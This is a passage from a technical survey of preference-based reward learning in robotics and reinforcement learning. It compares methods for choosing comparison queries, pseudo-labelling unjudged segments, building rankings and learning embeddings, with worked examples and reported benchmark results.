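To calculate information gain, a learner needs a varied set of plausible rewards. Such a set is easy to produce when the reward has four weights but hard when it is a neural network with thousands. Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, makes this manageable by letting the network's weights vary in only 200 directions. It is named after the extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track things like a vehicle's position from noisy measurements.

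The method trains a network on eight answered comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of its weights during training. A standard matrix decomposition then finds the directions in which the snapshots varied most. This lets the method describe the network with 200 coordinates instead of more than 4,000 weights. The learner's belief about the reward is a normal distribution over these coordinates.

To choose a question, the learner draws 100 sets of coordinates from this distribution and converts each into a full network. It uses the predictions of the 100 networks to calculate the information gain of pairs in a pool of 150,000, and asks about the best one. After the answer, the Kalman filter adjusts the belief:

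new mean = old mean + K × (answer − predicted probability)

The answer is 1 if the person picked the first segment and 0 otherwise. The factor K is large when the learner is uncertain and the prediction is sensitive to the coordinates.

Suppose, for example, that a single coordinate z has mean 0 and variance 0.07, the starting variance in the experiments, and that the first segment's total reward exceeds the second's by 4z. The predicted probability that the person picks the first segment is then 0.5. With the experiments' noise setting, also 0.07, K is 0.5. If the person picks the first segment, the mean rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 and the variance halves to 0.035. The predicted difference in reward is now 1, which raises the predicted probability to 0.73. The filter can then discard the answer, whereas an ensemble has to retrain on all the answers so far.

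Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 collections of recorded behaviour from walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. Each learner asked 60 questions about 50-step segments, and a script answered them, getting 5% to 15% wrong. The score was the log-likelihood of 3,000 held-out answers. The table shows the normalised area under the learning curve, which is roughly the average score over the 60 questions.

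| Method | Benefit of choosing by information gain over random choice | Lead of PreferenceEKF when both choose |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 |
| Random sampling of the last layer | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 |

Dropout gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it. The Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty from how sharply the training loss rises around the best fit. The last method runs a long random search over the weights of the final layer. It took about 13 hours, compared with 12 minutes for PreferenceEKF.

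PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05 when both chose their questions. Choosing questions instead of asking random ones raised PreferenceEKF's score by only 0.01, so it would have beaten the ensemble by about 0.04 even if only the ensemble had chosen its questions. Most of its advantage came from learning more from each answer. It also started ahead because the warm-up left it less overfitted to the first eight answers.

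In a smaller test with five sampled networks per method, the final log-likelihoods were −0.22 for PreferenceEKF, −0.52 for the ensemble and −0.77 for dropout. These correspond to typical probabilities of 80%, 60% and 46% for the correct answer, so dropout did worse than a coin flip. With 100 networks, the ensemble reached 73%, close to PreferenceEKF's 77%.

The rule for selecting questions also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or entropy, PreferenceEKF no longer did better than with random questions. Overall, information gain was the best of the three rules and entropy was the worst.

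With answers from real people, choosing the questions didn't improve any of the five methods, and none predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the answers came from many people with different preferences, while their method assumes a single set of preferences. They also tested the methods on recordings from five real robot arms on three tasks, such as putting a block in a bowl. Each comparison paired a successful attempt with a failed one. PreferenceEKF and the last-layer method predicted held-out outcomes best. With camera images, PreferenceEKF did about as well as an ensemble, and the benefit of choosing questions varied from task to task.

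These differences did not carry over when Zhou and Biyik froze the learned rewards and trained policies on the recordings. The policies from all the methods performed similarly, either as well as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse. This test is lenient, like other tests on fixed recordings.

### Questions about what the person taught badly

A robot often has some demonstrations before it asks for any comparisons. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry a mug may keep it well away from a laptop but give little thought to its distance from a bystander. If the robot treats everything in the demonstrations as equally reliable, it may start with a wrong belief about how much that distance matters and use its first comparisons to correct it.

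In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) sort the reward's features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant before the robot asks its first question. The robot keeps what it learned from demonstrations about the well-taught features. For the poorly taught ones, it discards that evidence and treats every weight as equally plausible. A language model helps to identify irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, and the robot assumes their weights are close to zero. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about the poorly taught features, so the ordinary information-gain rule picks pairs that differ in them.

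In simulation, the robot began with ten demonstrations in one of two scenes. Merker and colleagues scored each learned reward by the true reward of the 20 trajectories it ranked highest in a held-out set. Compared with the standard method, which also used information gain, the new starting belief improved the score by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene with a stove. When the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it started out worse and needed answers to recover.

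The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on it. In a study with 12 people and ten questions per task, the new starting belief and the explanations each led to better rewards, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier and reduced the reported workload. The researchers told the robot which feature was poorly taught, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify that feature itself.

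Explanations can make the learned reward worse if they continue for too long. In the simulations with one poorly taught feature, rewards improved quickly and then got worse. When a person considers only the distance to the bystander, the robot can't learn from their answer how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. Some participants noticed this too and were unsure how to weigh the named feature against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

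An older way to get more from each question is to also ask which feature decided the person's choice. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) compared this with plain comparisons, using up to 40 questions. The extra answers led to a more accurate reward for the same number of questions, even when people sometimes named the wrong feature. A transfer test also measured how much true reward the robot lost in other environments. As with the reasons in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, the extra answers take effort that the number of questions doesn't reflect.

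### Choosing questions for the policy

Making the learned reward more accurate doesn't always improve the policy. For example, two reward models may disagree strongly about how bad various falls are, but resolving that disagreement won't improve a policy that never falls. Some methods therefore choose comparisons by their likely effect on the policy.

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for fixed recordings. The method trains several reward models and, for each one, a value function that predicts the total future reward from each state. It then selects the two trajectories whose difference in value varies most between the value functions. If one value function gives them 10 and 4 and another gives them 5 and 9, the differences are 6 and −4, and the pair's score is the gap between those, which is 10. If the second function gave them 5 and −1, both differences would be 6 and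 the score would be zero. When the method later trains the policy, it gives less weight to future rewards where the value estimates vary most, which makes the policy less likely to exploit an overestimate.

With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE averaged a normalised score of 65.3 on ten Meta-World tasks. The best competing method, which also selects comparisons by their relevance to the policy, scored 57.0, and a method based on reward disagreement scored 30.4. In mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross, the three methods scored 56.8, 52.8 and 27.1, in the same order.

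An ablation on seven tasks kept the training method the same and varied how the questions were chosen. Random questions gave an average score of 58.1, questions chosen by reward disagreement 56.8, and OPRIDE's questions 83.5. Nearly two thirds of the improvement came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping. On inserting a peg, the score rose from 13.8 with random questions to 79.0 with OPRIDE's.

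Yang and colleagues also trained policies without a reward. On the object-pushing task, these scored 57.5, close to OPRIDE's 59.1 and well above the competing methods, which scored between 1.8 and 30.7. A poor reward learned from ten answers can therefore be worse than none. On sweeping, however, the policy without a reward scored 29.0, while OPRIDE scored 78.5.

An agent that is still gathering experience can also choose which behaviour to produce for comparison. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train three ensembles to predict the reward, the robot's movements and the long-term value. A planner simulates many action sequences and scores each by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty in the three ensembles. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. After the query budget runs out, the robot switches to an ordinary learned policy.

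UBP2 uses an unusual rule to choose questions. It scores each pair by adding the average probability that the first segment wins to the spread of that probability across the ensemble. A pair that every model rates at 0.99 scores 0.99, while a pair that half the models rate at 0.2 and half at 0.8 scores only 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The rule can therefore favour the first pair, even though its winner is almost certain and asking about it gives no information gain. The rule may help by bringing promising behaviour into the comparisons.

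The budgets ranged from 500 scripted answers for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering a nail. Over ten Meta-World tasks, UBP2's average success rate during training was 76.1%. It was 69.3% without the selection rule, and 62.6% without the rule or any of the uncertainty bonuses. On harder tasks, the rule also did better than choosing comparisons by entropy or disagreement, and with entropy the robot almost never opened a door. These are alongside tests. On one of two tasks with camera images, a simpler method without planning did better than UBP2.

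In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) varied the balance between refining the best candidates and resolving uncertainty. Their learner searched for the minimum of a function shaped like a curved valley, using only comparisons between points. In 38 runs, it needed the fewest comparisons when it gave the two aims equal weight.

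Asking mainly about promising behaviour probably leaves the reward less accurate for poor behaviour. This matters little for the agent that gathered the comparisons, but McKinney and colleagues' experiments suggest it could make a new policy perform worse. Neither OPRIDE nor UBP2 tests a new policy that explores freely on the frozen reward.

### When random choice does as well

Selecting comparisons carefully has often worked no better than choosing them at random. Cercola and colleagues point out that the 2017 rule, which picks the comparisons an ensemble disagrees on most, made performance worse on some tasks. In PEBBLE, choosing comparisons by uncertainty helped on a four-legged walker but not on two simpler robots. On OPRIDE's seven tasks, choosing by disagreement did slightly worse on average than choosing at random.

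Selecting comparisons may help little on an easy task. If the reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, nearly any pair of segments with different speeds is informative, and a random pool contains many of them. Selection should help most when useful pairs are rare. This may be why IMPEC matched random choice with a fifth as many questions in grid worlds where only a few recordings contradicted a false rule.

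Poor uncertainty estimates are another cause. In Zhou and Biyik's table, the same information-gain rule helps an ensemble but makes no difference for dropout. A selection rule that prefers unusual pairs may also collect few of the ordinary ones that the policy will meet most often, so a reward model can fit the chosen pairs well and still guide the policy badly.

Wrong answers could also do more damage, because a selected question is meant to settle something important and the learner won't return to it if little uncertainty remains on that point. There are too few tests with real people to show how often this happens. Merker and colleagues tested 12 people and Biyik and colleagues tested 10, both using rewards with a handful of known features.

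### Near-ties in practice

Drago and colleagues' theory favours asking about near-ties. PreferenceEKF also tends to adjust its belief most after these comparisons, because the slope of the choice curve is greatest when the predicted rewards are equal. In the one-coordinate example, K was 0.5 at a predicted probability of 0.5. At 0.993 it would be about 0.03, so even a surprising answer would hardly change the belief.

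*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) compared information gain with an older rule called volume removal, which looks for questions where either answer would rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. Two identical trajectories get a perfect score under volume removal. Every candidate gives each trajectory a 50% chance of being chosen, so either answer appears to remove half of the possibilities, but neither changes how likely the candidates are relative to one another. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in every environment. Learning was also faster with information gain in all cases, and there were fewer wrong answers, especially among the early questions.

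The theory and the user study conflict less than they seem to, because the person can have a clear preference even when the learner's prediction is close to a tie. In question A of the earlier table, the learner's average prediction is 0.5. But the person will choose the first segment 90% of the time if candidate 1 is right, and the second segment 90% of the time if candidate 2 is right. The person has a fairly clear preference in either case, but the learner can't yet predict which segment it favours. Selecting questions by information gain favours questions like this.

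A comparison that the person finds nearly tied is much less useful for telling rewards apart. If the two candidates predict 0.55 and 0.45, one answer changes the odds between them from 1:1 to only 1.2:1. To reach the 9:1 odds that one answer to question A gives, one segment has to get 11 more votes than the other, which takes about 110 questions on average. Even that assumes people choose at exactly the predicted rates and don't favour the segment on the left.

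An "about equal" option makes near-ties less of a problem. The person no longer has to guess, and an "about equal" answer shows that the two rewards are close. In the simulations from *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, adding the option consistently reduced wrong answers and improved learning. In B-Pref, agents on the four-legged walker also learned more from a teacher that could declare ties.

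Near-ties are still the best way to measure the size of a difference once the order is known. But measuring a single difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 answers, and the learners in this section that used answers from real people had at most 150 per task.

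## Using unlabelled experience

Even well-chosen comparisons cover only a tiny part of an agent's behaviour. A run of one million steps contains about 16,700 non-overlapping 60-step segments, which can form about 139 million pairs, and a person might judge 400 of those pairs. The unjudged segments need no extra collection. PEBBLE uses them to train the policy, and other methods use them to learn features. They can also train the reward model if something supplies the missing preference labels.

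### Letting the reward model fill in answers

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, use the reward model's own predictions as answers. Their method builds on PEBBLE. After each session with the teacher, the program draws extra pairs at random from the agent's memory, 10 for every real answer if the budget is 1,000 or more and 100 if it is smaller. At each training step, the reward model predicts the winner of some of these pairs. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold, the program treats the prediction as if the teacher had given it. This invented answer is a pseudo-label. The program ignores the other pairs for that step, but it may use them later if the model becomes more certain. Training then minimises

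loss on real answers + λ × loss on accepted pseudo-labels

with λ = 1 and four unlabelled pairs in each batch for every labelled one.

The confidence threshold for accepting a pseudo-label is 0.999 for Window Open, Sweep Into and a running robot, and 0.99 for the other tasks. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.99 means a predicted difference of 4.6 in total reward, and 0.999 means 6.9. A single accepted pair changes the model very little, because a comparison pushes the two totals apart with a force of 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer. This force is 0.5 for a real answer about a pair the model scores equally, but at most 0.01 for a pseudo-label.

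SURF also uses temporal cropping to get more training pairs from the real answers. The teacher compares two 60-step segments. Each time the program uses the pair, it cuts both segments to the same random length between 45 and 55 steps, starting at random points, and keeps the teacher's answer. The lengths have to match because the model adds up rewards over steps. One answer can produce 1,441 different cropped pairs, although they overlap heavily. Park and colleagues assume that a person's choice would usually stay the same after such small cuts. It might not if the cut removes the event that decided the choice, such as a gripper closing.

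Cropping also gives the pseudo-labels more effect, because the model predicts the winner from the full segments and then trains on the cropped ones. If the reward is spread evenly, a difference of 4.6 over 60 steps shrinks to about 3.4 over 45 steps. The model's probability P for the predicted winner then falls from 0.99 to 0.97, which makes the gradient of the pair's loss with respect to the reward difference about three times as large.

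### How many answers SURF saved

With 400 comparisons on Window Open, SURF matched an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE did far worse with the same number. Park and colleagues conclude that PEBBLE needs about six times as many comparisons as SURF, because 2,500 were reported for PEBBLE on this task. But if PEBBLE's segments were 10 steps long, as they were on Sweep Into, the teacher saw 50,000 steps in those 2,500 comparisons, close to the 48,000 in SURF's 400 comparisons of 60-step segments. The sixfold ratio is therefore weaker evidence that SURF helps than the result with 400 comparisons each.

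SURF did better than PEBBLE with the same number of comparisons on all six Meta-World tasks tested, and on four it matched training on the true reward. On a two-legged walker, Park and colleagues tested budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 comparisons. SURF improved on PEBBLE at every budget, with the largest gains at 50 and 100. With 100 comparisons, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped on their own, and using both worked best. All these results come from tests with a flawless scripted teacher.

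The walker learned about equally well with thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999, but less well with 0.95. Image classifiers often use 0.95, but Park and colleagues suggest that comparisons need a higher threshold because they have only two possible outcomes, so guessing already gives a probability of 0.5. Using seven unlabelled pairs per labelled pair instead of four also made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the network began to fit its own predictions too closely.

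### When a prediction repeats a mistake

Pseudo-labels extend a rule learned from the judged segments to the others, on the assumption that it holds there too. They add no information about what the teacher wants. Suppose the model has learned from a few answers that an open drawer is better than a closed one. Pseudo-labels apply this rule to thousands of clips with the arm in different positions, and make the model less likely to give an open drawer a middling reward. If the rule is right, the learned reward then separates open drawers from closed ones more clearly.

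If the rule is wrong, the same process makes the error harder to remove. The feeding robot's mistaken reward, −d, would give a predicted probability of almost exactly 1 that a spoon well behind the mouth is preferred to one at the mouth, so the wrong pseudo-label passes any threshold. If the set of answers is fixed, no later comparison can correct the error.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests SURF with ten answers per task on fixed recordings. It also tests its own method, VOTP, which adds thousands of pseudo-labels from a different source. The table gives normalised scores for the hopper and walker robots and the average success rate (%) across four Meta-World tasks.

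| Recordings | Ten answers only | SURF | VOTP | Scripted answers for all pairs | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, from training | 36.5 | 9.3 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 87.5 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 89.1 | 65.5 | 105.7 | 101.9 | 104.5 |
| Walker, from training | 32.4 | 64.9 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 72.6 |
| Meta-World | 31.0 | 49.0 | 67.6 | 73.1 | 71.0 |

SURF doubled the walker's score but cut one of the hopper's scores by three quarters. Luu and colleagues attribute the hopper results to confirmation bias, in which a reward model trained on ten answers makes many wrong predictions and then learns from them.

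VOTP derives pseudo-labels by matching unjudged segments to similar judged ones, not from the reward model. A network pretrained on videos of people turns each segment into a vector for this matching. If C resembles A, D resembles B, and the teacher preferred A to B, VOTP labels C as preferred to D. The matching is a transport plan, a table of weights that pairs judged and unjudged segments at the lowest total distance. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for A–C and B–D and 0.1 for A–D and B–C. The evidence for C is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15, out of a possible 0.25, so its normalised score is 0.6. VOTP adds up this evidence over all the judged pairs and drops unjudged pairs with low scores.

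In tests with 5 to 1,000 comparisons, ordinary reward learning needed about 50 to 100 to match the true reward on the hopper and walker recordings, and about 1,000 on Meta-World. VOTP needed fewer on every task except one with the walker. A real robot arm trained with VOTP on five human comparisons lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 of 10 when trained without pseudo-labels. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference well, but the ordinary reward model did visibly err by giving high rewards to part of a failed attempt.

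These are lenient retraining tests on fixed recordings. Luu and colleagues also changed the lighting, textures and backgrounds in the unjudged videos, and average success stayed between 74% and 82%. This shows that the matching still works when the visuals change, but it doesn't test whether the reward transfers, because the reward took the robot's numerical state as input.

### Safeguards against bad pseudo-labels

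*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) accepts a pseudo-label only if the prediction is confident and several reward models roughly agree on it. It also generates the unjudged behaviour, using a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. Like averaging several reward models, the agreement rule can't remove a mistake that all of them share.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which learns the preferences of individual chatbot users, instead discards the reward model's weights after each round and trains a new model on the real answers and the latest pseudo-labels. With 25 comparisons from each user in the training set, it predicted 83.0% of held-out choices, against 81.3% for the best competing method. For new users with 12 comparisons each, it predicted 81.0% of held-out choices, against 78.4%.

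PerSPL labels single responses instead of pairs, which is difficult because comparisons within a prompt don't determine how its rewards compare with those for another prompt. A reward model might rank every pair correctly while giving two responses to one prompt rewards of 101 and 100, and two responses to another prompt 1 and 0. A single cut-off would then label both responses to the first prompt as better than both responses to the second. To prevent this, PerSPL pulls the average reward of each compared pair towards zero. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) also labels single responses, using a cut-off that it estimates from the real comparisons.

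### Inferred answers in a maze

In *Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022), comparisons inferred from human answers helped with fixed behaviour but did harm in a training loop. The method groups trajectories that stay close together at every step, uses human answers to rank the groups, and assumes that any trajectory in a higher group beats any trajectory in a lower one. In a maze, this turned 100 human answers about 100 random trajectories into 4,115 ordered pairs.

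With 100 human answers, adding the inferred pairs raised held-out accuracy from 79.8% to 84.7%. The researchers then trained new policies on the frozen rewards. The policy trained on the reward from the human answers alone only moved downwards, while the one trained on the reward that included inferred pairs moved meaningfully through the maze. With 200 human answers, adding the inferred pairs barely changed accuracy (89.3%, compared with 89.6% without them), but the policy again improved. Among the methods in this section, only this one was tested by training new policies that could explore freely, and the test used the same maze as the comparisons.

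Ward and colleagues also ran a version that repeatedly trained a policy, collected its trajectories and updated the reward. Inference increased the number of pairs after 15 minutes from 131 to 773, but the policy was worse, which they call surprising. This may be because a wrong inference in the loop not only makes the reward less accurate, as it would with fixed trajectories, but also changes which states the next policy visits and what the next comparisons cover. Each setting had only one learned reward, so chance could also explain the result.

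### Turning a ranking into many pairs

A program can also derive extra answers from a ranking. Ten ranked segments give 45 ordered pairs, because each segment beats all those below it. This depends on transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. To build the ranking, the program compares each new segment with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ranking ten segments takes at most 25 answers, which gives at least 1.8 pairs per answer. Ranking a hundred takes at most 573 answers and gives 4,950 pairs, or at least 8.6 per answer.

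As with IMPEC's sorted list, the extra pairs add no information that the ranking lacks. They help by putting all the segments on one scale. If the teacher only compares A with B and C with D, the network can place C and D anywhere relative to A and B, whereas a ranking fixes the order of all four. The number of segments ranked between two others also roughly indicates how far apart those two are.

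*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a partial ranking called SeqRank. One version compares each new segment with the previous one, which gives about 1.39 pairs per answer on average. Another compares each new segment with the best so far. If the new segment wins, it also ranks above every segment the old best had beaten, and the average approaches two pairs per answer.

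Comparing each segment with the best so far raised average reward by 29.0% on five locomotion tasks, with 200 to 40,000 scripted answers per task. Nearly two thirds of this gain came from a four-legged walker, whose reward rose from 354 to 729 with 1,000 answers. On six Meta-World tasks with 1,000 to 20,000 answers, the average success rate rose from 65.7% to 82.1%, a relative gain of 25.0%. Comparing with the previous segment raised the success rate by only 1.2%. People were also more satisfied comparing with the best so far, rating it 3.93 out of 5, against 2.20 for unrelated pairs.

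After 800 answers, a real robot arm succeeded at placing a block 34.4% of the time with unrelated pairs and 50.5% of the time with the best-so-far version. The simulated and real experiments are all alongside tests.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) presents LiRE, which builds full rankings of segments by binary search and allows ties. It starts a new list after every 100 answers. Each list then contains about 47 segments in about nine tied groups, and each answer yields 11.3 pairs on average. Without ties, 100 answers would be enough to rank about 26 segments in the worst case.

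LiRE also replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

P(A preferred to B) = R(A) / [R(A) + R(B)]

where all rewards are positive. This spreads out the rewards of good segments, because predicting a 99% preference now takes a total 99 times as large instead of one larger by 4.6. The table separates the effects of the two changes. It shows success rates, in percent, after 500 answers.

| Task | Ordinary pairs and formula | Ranked lists only | New formula only | Both |
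|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Close | 10.3 | 22.7 | 11.3 | 51.5 |
| Dial Turn | 50.2 | 65.9 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Lever Pull | 50.5 | 57.9 | 70.2 | 95.7 |

Across eight tasks, an ordinary reward model's average success rate was 40.4% with 500 answers and 43.8% with 1,000. LiRE's was 74.8% and 82.9%, and the true reward gave 86.1%. Kang and Oh's ordinary reward model also hardly improved on these tasks between 500 and 1,000 answers. On Box Close, LiRE rose from 51.5% to 89.1% with the same increase in answers. So the recordings contained enough behaviour to learn the task, and the ordinary model's plateau came partly from how the answers were arranged and fitted. On Sweep, however, LiRE did slightly worse than the ordinary model. These too are lenient retraining tests.

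Luu and colleagues tested LiRE with ten answers per task. It averaged 64% on their four Meta-World tasks, compared with 31% for ten unrelated pairs and 67.6% for VOTP.

### What a wrong answer does to a ranking

As with IMPEC, one wrong answer can corrupt several pairs. Suppose nine segments are in the right order and the tenth is worse than all of them. The program first compares the tenth with the fifth, and the teacher wrongly prefers the tenth. Even if every later answer is correct, the tenth segment ends up just above the fifth, and five of the 45 pairs are wrong. The pairs implied by a ranked list are always consistent with one another, so they can't reveal the mistake.

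Even so, LiRE worked fairly well when Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the answers, and its success rate fell less than that of unrelated pairs fitted with the same formula. On Lever Pull, LiRE with 30% errors did better than unrelated pairs without errors. One of the researchers also gave 200 answers for each method on a button-pressing task. With the new formula used for all three, success was 90.7% with LiRE, 74.1% with SeqRank and 43.3% with unrelated pairs.

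Preferences can be intransitive even when nobody makes a mistake. A person might prefer A to B because it is faster, B to C because it is safer, and C to A because it is smoother. Choi and colleagues point out that no single reward number can represent such preferences, so the problem affects ordinary comparisons too. Ties cause a more common problem. If the teacher treats differences of up to 12.5 as ties, a segment worth 30 ties with segments worth 40 and 20, but the segment worth 40 beats the one worth 20, and a list can still put all three in one group.

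Ranking has a practical cost as well, because several people can't work on the same list at once.

### Several answers from one viewing

If a person prefers one robot's speed and another's care, asking them to pick an overall winner records neither preference. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people compare two videos separately on criteria such as speed, smoothness and hygiene. In some tasks, people wrote the criteria themselves. A single reward model takes a video and the name of a criterion and returns a score. The policy then learns which actions go with which combination of scores, and the user asks it for high scores.

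For a task of putting toast on a plate, 295 pairs of videos produced about 1,477 answers, or five per pair. Collecting each answer was about 1.85 times as fast as collecting one overall preference, because people watched each pair only once. If that speed-up applies to this task, labelling a pair took about 2.7 times as long as making an ordinary comparison, so the number of pairs understates the labelling time and the number of answers overstates it.

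Torne and colleagues compared the method with overall preferences on the same number of pairs, and then on many more. The table gives percentage success rates on a real robot, with the number of pairs in brackets.

| Task | Overall preference | Overall preference, more pairs | Several criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 64 (325) | 77 (1,625) | 94 (325) |
| Plating toast | 0 (295) | 10 (1,492) | 70 (295) |
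| Folding shorts | 25 (239) | 30 (1,336) | 55 (239) |
| Cube into a chosen bowl | 43 (250) | 19 (800) | 81 (250) |

The extra pairs raised the average for overall preferences only from 33% to 34%, while separate criteria reached 75%. For the toast task, the larger set of overall preferences would have taken nearly twice as long to collect as the separate criteria. Each rate comes from 20 attempts, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

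Better answers explain only part of the improvement. In a simulated task with two objects to put away, a policy that received each score separately succeeded 84% of the time. Success was 18% when Torne and colleagues averaged the scores from the same kind of reward model and used the average to weight the training examples. With the same number of answers, overall preferences gave 79% success, which is within the margin of error of the full method. The separate scores also let a user send the cube to a different bowl without new comparisons, but people had already judged placements in all three bowls.

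## Learning an embedding first

An embedding learned from unlabelled experience can also give the reward model a better input. It is a vector that summarises a state, an image or a whole segment. With this input, the comparisons only have to show how the reward depends on the embedding, not on every joint angle or pixel.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 64 features. Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error scales as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. With 1,600 comparisons, √(64/1,600) is 0.2. If an embedding reduces the 64 features to 8, it takes only 200 comparisons, an eighth as many, to reach the same value, since √(8/200) is also 0.2. This saving depends on the 8 features still determining the reward and on the comparisons varying all of them.

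The length of the vector can overstate the number of unknown directions. Most training programs penalise large weights, so directions in which the embedding hardly varies have little effect on the fit. A standard measure of the effective dimension is

d_eff = Σ vᵢ / (vᵢ + λ)

where vᵢ is the variance of the embedding in direction i and λ is the strength of the penalty. If an embedding of 256 numbers has a variance of 1 in 8 directions and 0.001 in the other 248, and λ is 0.1, the effective dimension is about 10. A long vector can therefore be cheap to learn from, provided the reward depends mainly on the directions that vary a lot.

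### When the embedding drops a feature

A coffee-carrying robot might use an embedding that records the length of its route but not the tilt of the mug. In the kitchen where a person compares routes, the short route passes under a shelf, and the robot has to tilt the mug to get through. The person prefers the long route because nothing spills. The reward model can't represent tilt, so it learns that longer routes are better, and it correctly predicts every held-out answer from that kitchen. In a kitchen without the shelf, a policy trained on this reward takes the longest route it can find. More comparisons from the first kitchen would make the model more confident without correcting the error.

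An embedding with a missing feature can be the better choice when answers are scarce. Suppose the missing feature adds a fixed 0.1 to the error. With 200 answers, the 8-number embedding has an error of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, while the full 64 features have an error of √(64/200) ≈ 0.57. With 20,000 answers, the errors are 0.12 and 0.06. The two are equal at about 2,700 answers. Most experiments with embeddings use fewer than that, so a flawed embedding can have the lower error in them. But the fixed error may be much larger than 0.1 in a new setting, as it is in the second kitchen.

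### Learning to predict the next state

In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) present REED, a method that learns an embedding by predicting what happens next and can be added to PEBBLE and similar systems. Before each session with the teacher, REED draws steps from everything the agent has done so far. One network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and a third combines the two into a vector. A linear layer predicts the embedding of the next state from this vector.

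The reward model uses the same three networks, with a different linear layer on top that turns the vector into a reward. Training on the comparisons fits this layer and adjusts the networks beneath it. Metcalf and colleagues expect the reward to generalise better across states and actions with similar outcomes. For instance, if two torques both topple the robot, their vectors should be similar, so a comparison that ranks one fall as worse should also lower the reward for the other.

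*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) reports more extensive tests. The table compares PEBBLE with and without REED when a scripted teacher answers without error. Each score is the agent's true reward divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training, so an agent that learns faster than this baseline can score above 1.

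| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | With REED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| | 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged walker | 50 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Running robot | 50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| | 500 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

REED with 50 answers matched PEBBLE with 500 on the four-legged walker but fell somewhat short of it on the other two robots, so Metcalf and colleagues' description of the locomotion results as matching existing methods with a tenth of the comparisons is true of only one robot in three. REED also did better than SURF, which scored between 0.47 and 0.55 on the three robots with 50 answers. When the teacher got 10% of 500 answers wrong on the four-legged walker, REED's score fell from 1.10 to 0.64, which was still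 above PEBBLE's 0.48.

REED probably helps by placing situations with similar consequences close together, which may lower the effective dimension. A shorter vector can't explain these gains, because the state embeddings for the running robot and the four-legged walker have 17 and 78 numbers, as many as the raw states, and the layer that computes the reward takes 256 numbers as input.

Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether another extra training task would work as well as predicting the next state. In runs with camera images, they trained the encoder to match each image with a slightly altered copy of itself. With 50 answers on the two-legged walker, this raised the score from 5.5% to 5.6%, whereas predicting the next state raised it to 18% or 28%, depending on the version.

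The evidence is weaker for the robot-arm tasks. REED requires a reward network that encodes states and actions separately, and Metcalf and colleagues tested this network without the prediction task. It didn't help on the walkers, but with 2,500 answers it scored 0.58 on Button Press and 0.33 on Sweep Into, better than full REED on both. Much of REED's apparent gain on the robot-arm tasks may therefore come from the network's design.

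Predicting the next state can also become too easy. One version of REED only trains the predicted embedding to match the actual one. On Meta-World, where states look nearly alike to the network, this version often learned to give every state the same embedding. The version in the table avoids this by also pushing the prediction away from the embeddings of other states. But each Meta-World episode has its own goal position, so the network can pick out the right next state by matching the goal, without learning what the actions do.

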